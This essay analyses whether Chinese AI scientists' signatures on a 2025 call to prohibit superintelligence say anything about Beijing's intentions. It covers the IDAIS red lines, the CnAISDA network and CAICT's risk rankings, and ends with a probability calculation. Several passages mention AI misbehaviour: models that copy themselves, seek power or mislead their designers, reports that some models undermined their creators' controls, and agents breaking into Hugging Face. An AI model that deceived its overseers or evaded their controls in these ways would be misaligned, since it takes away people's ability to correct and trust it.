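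It is unclear whether two other well-known figures, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, signed. Zeng studies the ethics and safety of AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, interviewed him about the call for a "prohibition", and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts in English. Zeng argued that it was better to slow down a bit than to risk an irreversible disaster, but the excerpts do not mention a signature. MIRI lists two letters that he signed in 2023 but not this one. That is only weak evidence that he didn't sign, since MIRI also omits Yao's signature, which newspapers had reported. It is equally unclear whether Xue, a Tsinghua specialist in AI policy, signed this letter, though he has signed other warnings.

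Asia Business Daily does not name the head of any Chinese AI company among the signatories. It would not be surprising if none had signed, given the ambitions of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### Prohibition, red lines and safeguards

The same scientists have endorsed many other texts, most of them milder than a prohibition. In March 2023 Zeng signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments for six months. That May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and both Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang signed it. In July Zeng briefed the UN Security Council at the meeting where China's ambassador asked for a "stop button". He warned that AI might cause human extinction in the short or long term, and said people had given superintelligence no "practical reasons" to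 protect them. The passages that MIRI quotes contain no request for a ban.

Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have put more of their effort into the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which they founded in 2023 with Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner. Chinese and Western scientists have met five times through IDAIS and usually sign a joint statement at the end. After the first meeting, near Oxford, they asked governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres and require outside audits, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They also wanted red lines that no AI system may cross, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

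The scientists wrote the red lines down in Beijing in March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they list five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance"
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
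- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

To enforce these limits, the signatories proposed registering training runs above a compute or capability threshold. They would also admit a country to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the common standard. This goes much further than anything Beijing has proposed, and China might be wary of it because it exports so much.

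*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the series' own page, also lists people from Chinese companies among the signatories in Beijing, including Zhipu's founder, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang. They could sign without giving up their companies' ambitions, because a developer may still build more powerful AI as long as people approve each improvement and the system stays within the other limits.

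In practice the red lines might come close to a prohibition. The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who could not build a system far more intelligent than themselves unless they showed that it could not deceive them. The main difference is that under the Statement on Superintelligence, work stops until scientists agree that it is safe, whereas under the red lines it continues until a particular system fails to meet the standard.

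The later meetings mostly added ways to make such limits work. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked for emergency agreements between governments and more research on verification. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls for developers to show their own national authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. In Shanghai in July 2025, after evidence that some models already undermined their creators' controls, the scientists called for red lines that an international body could verify.

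The most recent meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, came six months after Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the call for prohibition. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that both signed the new declaration. It focuses on criminals and other non-state groups, which the scientists thought could gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. They wanted stronger safeguards on models and better protection for critical infrastructure, and mentioned loss of control as another future danger. Ten days after the meeting ended, Zeng and Xue joined a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence. Zeng said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, and Xue complained that regional and bilateral agreements on AI were too fragmented.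 Neither endorses a ban in the remarks MIRI quotes.

Yao, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang also sat on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, whose principles include human oversight and the ability to interrupt a running system. The table groups the main texts and events by what their supporters wanted.

| Date | Text or event | Chinese experts involved | What they supported |
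|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter on giant AI experiments | Zeng | A six-month pause |
| July 2023 | Security Council briefing | Zeng | A warning of extinction |
| October 2023 | IDAIS, Oxford | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng | Red lines and safeguards |
| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, Xue, company leaders | Red lines |
| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, Xue | Safeguards to enforce red lines |
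| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Yao and Xue attended | Verifiable red lines and safeguards |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Prohibition until two conditions hold |
| April 2026 | IDAIS, London | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Safeguards against misuse |
| April 2026 | Panel with Sanders | Zeng, Xue | A warning and better coordination |
| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus | Yao, Xue, Ya-Qin Zhang | Safeguards |

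Only the October 2025 statement is a call to prohibit superintelligence. The scientists' most consistent position since 2023 is that developers should not cross certain limits and should have to prove that they won't.

### How close these scientists are to the government

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, examines the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), through which several of these scientists now represent China abroad. CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States.

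Those institutes test advanced models, but CnAISDA appeared to do no testing when Singer and colleagues studied it. They found no sign that it had its own staff or budget. It used a telephone number and address at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order, perhaps because the founders wanted to reassure foreigners about safety and Chinese officials about growth.

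The network's leading figures have much better access to government than its modest resources suggest. Xi has publicly praised Yao's scientific work in a letter. Xue is an outside adviser to the State Council and chaired a science ministry committee that in 2021 called for AI to remain under human control. Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed the Beijing and Venice statements, announced CnAISDA's launch and said the government had supported it.

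Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews and read hundreds of Chinese documents, find the claim of official support credible, but they could not establish which ministry gave it or what authority came with it. They suspect that Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions, and they describe its members' concern about catastrophe as a minority position in Chinese AI policy. Chinese officials therefore listen to Yao and Xue, but neither can make commitments to an American diplomat on those officials' behalf.

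The scientists may have influenced policy a little. In February 2025, CnAISDA's founders called for early-warning thresholds for AI that might threaten humanity. Two months later, the Party's Politburo held a study session on AI and asked for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi repeated the request in Shanghai in 2026. This sequence is consistent with officials having listened to the scientists, though China also uses these terms when planning for epidemics and other emergencies. Xi has not adopted any of the scientists' language about prohibition.

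### Chinese experts who put other risks or development first

MIRI's list of alarming quotations is useful for finding statements, but it can make Chinese experts look more united than they are. MIRI chose the quotations to support its case, so nobody can estimate from them how common the views are. The list quotes no Chinese official calling for a ban on superintelligence, which may be more informative than the quotations it does include. MIRI wants a halt and updated the list in October 2026, so if a leading official had publicly called for a ban, MIRI would probably have found and included the statement.

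The clearest disagreement comes from a member of the CnAISDA network, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. In November 2025 it published a report that ranks AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT gives loss of control over AGI "medium-low priority". CAICT accepts that the harm would be very severe but thinks it unlikely in the near future, and recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Data leaks from some chatbots rank higher because, though less serious, they are much more likely.

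Yao could agree with all of CAICT's estimates and still want a prohibition. A small chance of human extinction may matter more than a near certainty of losing some customers' data, and developers might not be able to correct the mistake. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a government should act on a grave danger before it becomes likely. CAICT's ranking is a reasonable way for a ministry to decide which tests companies will run next year, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone should build superintelligence.

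CAICT was more worried about hacking. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. At the time, though, a team from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions tried seven advanced models on realistic attacks, found that none could get past working defences, and concluded that they did not yet pose a significant threat. That conclusion is now out of date, since agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. TC260 has also begun to take reports of deceptive models seriously, so CAICT might now rank loss of control higher than it did in 2025.

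Fu Ying disagrees with Bengio about open-source models, although both belong to IDAIS. Bengio has warned that releasing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepts that open models may be easier to misuse, but argues that their transparency helps people find problems. Her view is closer to Beijing's policy and to the interests of Chinese companies, and would be hard to reconcile with a strict ban.

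Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is closer to Yao's position. He wants a national AI law, followed by a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of AI that threatened human survival. He admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. China's cabinet announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's plans have since become vaguer.

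### Four ways to read a signature

The simplest explanation is that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang believe what they signed. If so, they should say the same things at home as abroad and keep saying them when official priorities change. Yao has done both. In 2024 he said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. A year later, while Chinese leaders were celebrating DeepSeek's success, he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Zeng had begun signing warnings months before Beijing announced its first international initiative on AI. Scientists who were only repeating official policy probably wouldn't have started before it existed or gone so far beyond it.

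Beijing may also tolerate such statements because famous scientists bring China into discussions it might otherwise miss, and the government can always say they spoke for themselves. China Daily made a similar distinction when it printed Zeng's interview with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. In March 2024 senior officials met the IDAIS scientists in Beijing and "expressed enthusiasm" for their statement, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the organisers' side. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* took the officials' attendance as a hint of tacit government support. But the officials were responding to red lines, not a prohibition, and they could express polite enthusiasm without committing to anything. If a scientist suddenly withdrew a signature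 or Chinese media deleted reports of one, that would cast doubt on Beijing's tolerance.

A third possibility is that Beijing wanted the signatures as a signal to Washington. Governments sometimes float ideas through unofficial people because they can disown them later. If so, more such signatures should have appeared at about the same time, perhaps from retired diplomats and company heads, and state media should have covered them promptly. But China Daily's interview with Zeng appeared almost four months after the launch. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering. Liu Chong's graded responses seem more likely to be a signal of this kind, since he works at a state-linked think tank and offers Washington something specific to discuss. Evidence that Chinese negotiators had privately raised the idea of a prohibition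 would change this assessment.

Finally, the signatures may have no bearing on policy. In November 2025 Zeng co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, that proposed international procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the use of dangerous models. Concordia AI notes that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Concordia AI organises discussions of AI safety in China, so it had no obvious motive to play down official interest. Still, the government has invited these scientists onto its committees, and officials have used some of their vocabulary in speeches. A law like the one Zhou proposes, or compulsory tests for loss of control before release, would be good evidence that the scientists had also influenced policy.

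The best explanation of the record is that the scientists believe in prohibition and the government tolerates their saying so. This explains why they have gone further than their government for years without visible punishment, and why the government listens to them on monitoring but ignores them on prohibition.

### How much the signatures should change an estimate

A short calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much a signature of this kind can reveal. Suppose that before the statement appeared, an observer saw a 10 percent chance that Beijing would seriously negotiate a ban on superintelligence. Suppose also that prominent Chinese scientists would have an 80 percent chance of signing such a statement if Beijing were willing to negotiate, and a 50 percent chance if it were not.

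Out of 100 imagined cases, Beijing would be willing in ten, and the scientists would sign in eight of those. Beijing would be unwilling in the other 90, and the scientists would sign in 45 of those. The scientists would sign in 53 cases in total, and Beijing would be willing in eight of them, or about 15 percent. The signatures should therefore raise the observer's estimate slightly, from 10 to about 15 percent.

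The result depends mostly on the second probability, which measures how freely scientists can sign when their government does not share their aim. The other numbers in the table stay the same.

| Chance that they would sign if Beijing were unwilling | Estimate after seeing the signatures |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 10 percent |
| 50 percent | 15 percent |
| 10 percent | 47 percent |
| 5 percent | 64 percent |

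If Beijing lets eminent scientists sign whatever they like, their signatures are not evidence of its intentions, because the scientists would sign about as often whatever Beijing planned. If it allowed only signatures that suited its plans, each would be close to an official statement.

Chinese scientists appear to have a fair amount of freedom to sign warnings about AI. They have been doing so since 2023, and in that time Beijing has not publicly offered to limit its own AI development. Yao's fame and Xi's praise probably give him more room than a junior researcher has. But Singer and colleagues point out that university presidents in China are generally Party officials and that academic priorities have to fit national ones. A Tsinghua dean would probably not sign a text he expected to anger the leadership, so his chance of signing was presumably lower than if he were entirely free. A chance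 of around a half seems plausible, which leaves the estimate close to where it started.

Yao's and Ya-Qin Zhang's signatures are not independent evidence. The two men work at the same university, founded IDAIS together and presumably face the same political limits, so once one had signed, the other's signature was much less surprising. Applying the same update once for each man would give 22 percent, which overstates the evidence. The IDAIS statements add even less than the second signature, because their signatories did not ask for a general prohibition.

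A signature from someone with less freedom would be far more informative. Suppose a serving vice minister would sign with probability 0.3 if Beijing were willing to negotiate, and 0.01 if it were not. His signature would raise the same 10 percent estimate to about 77 percent.
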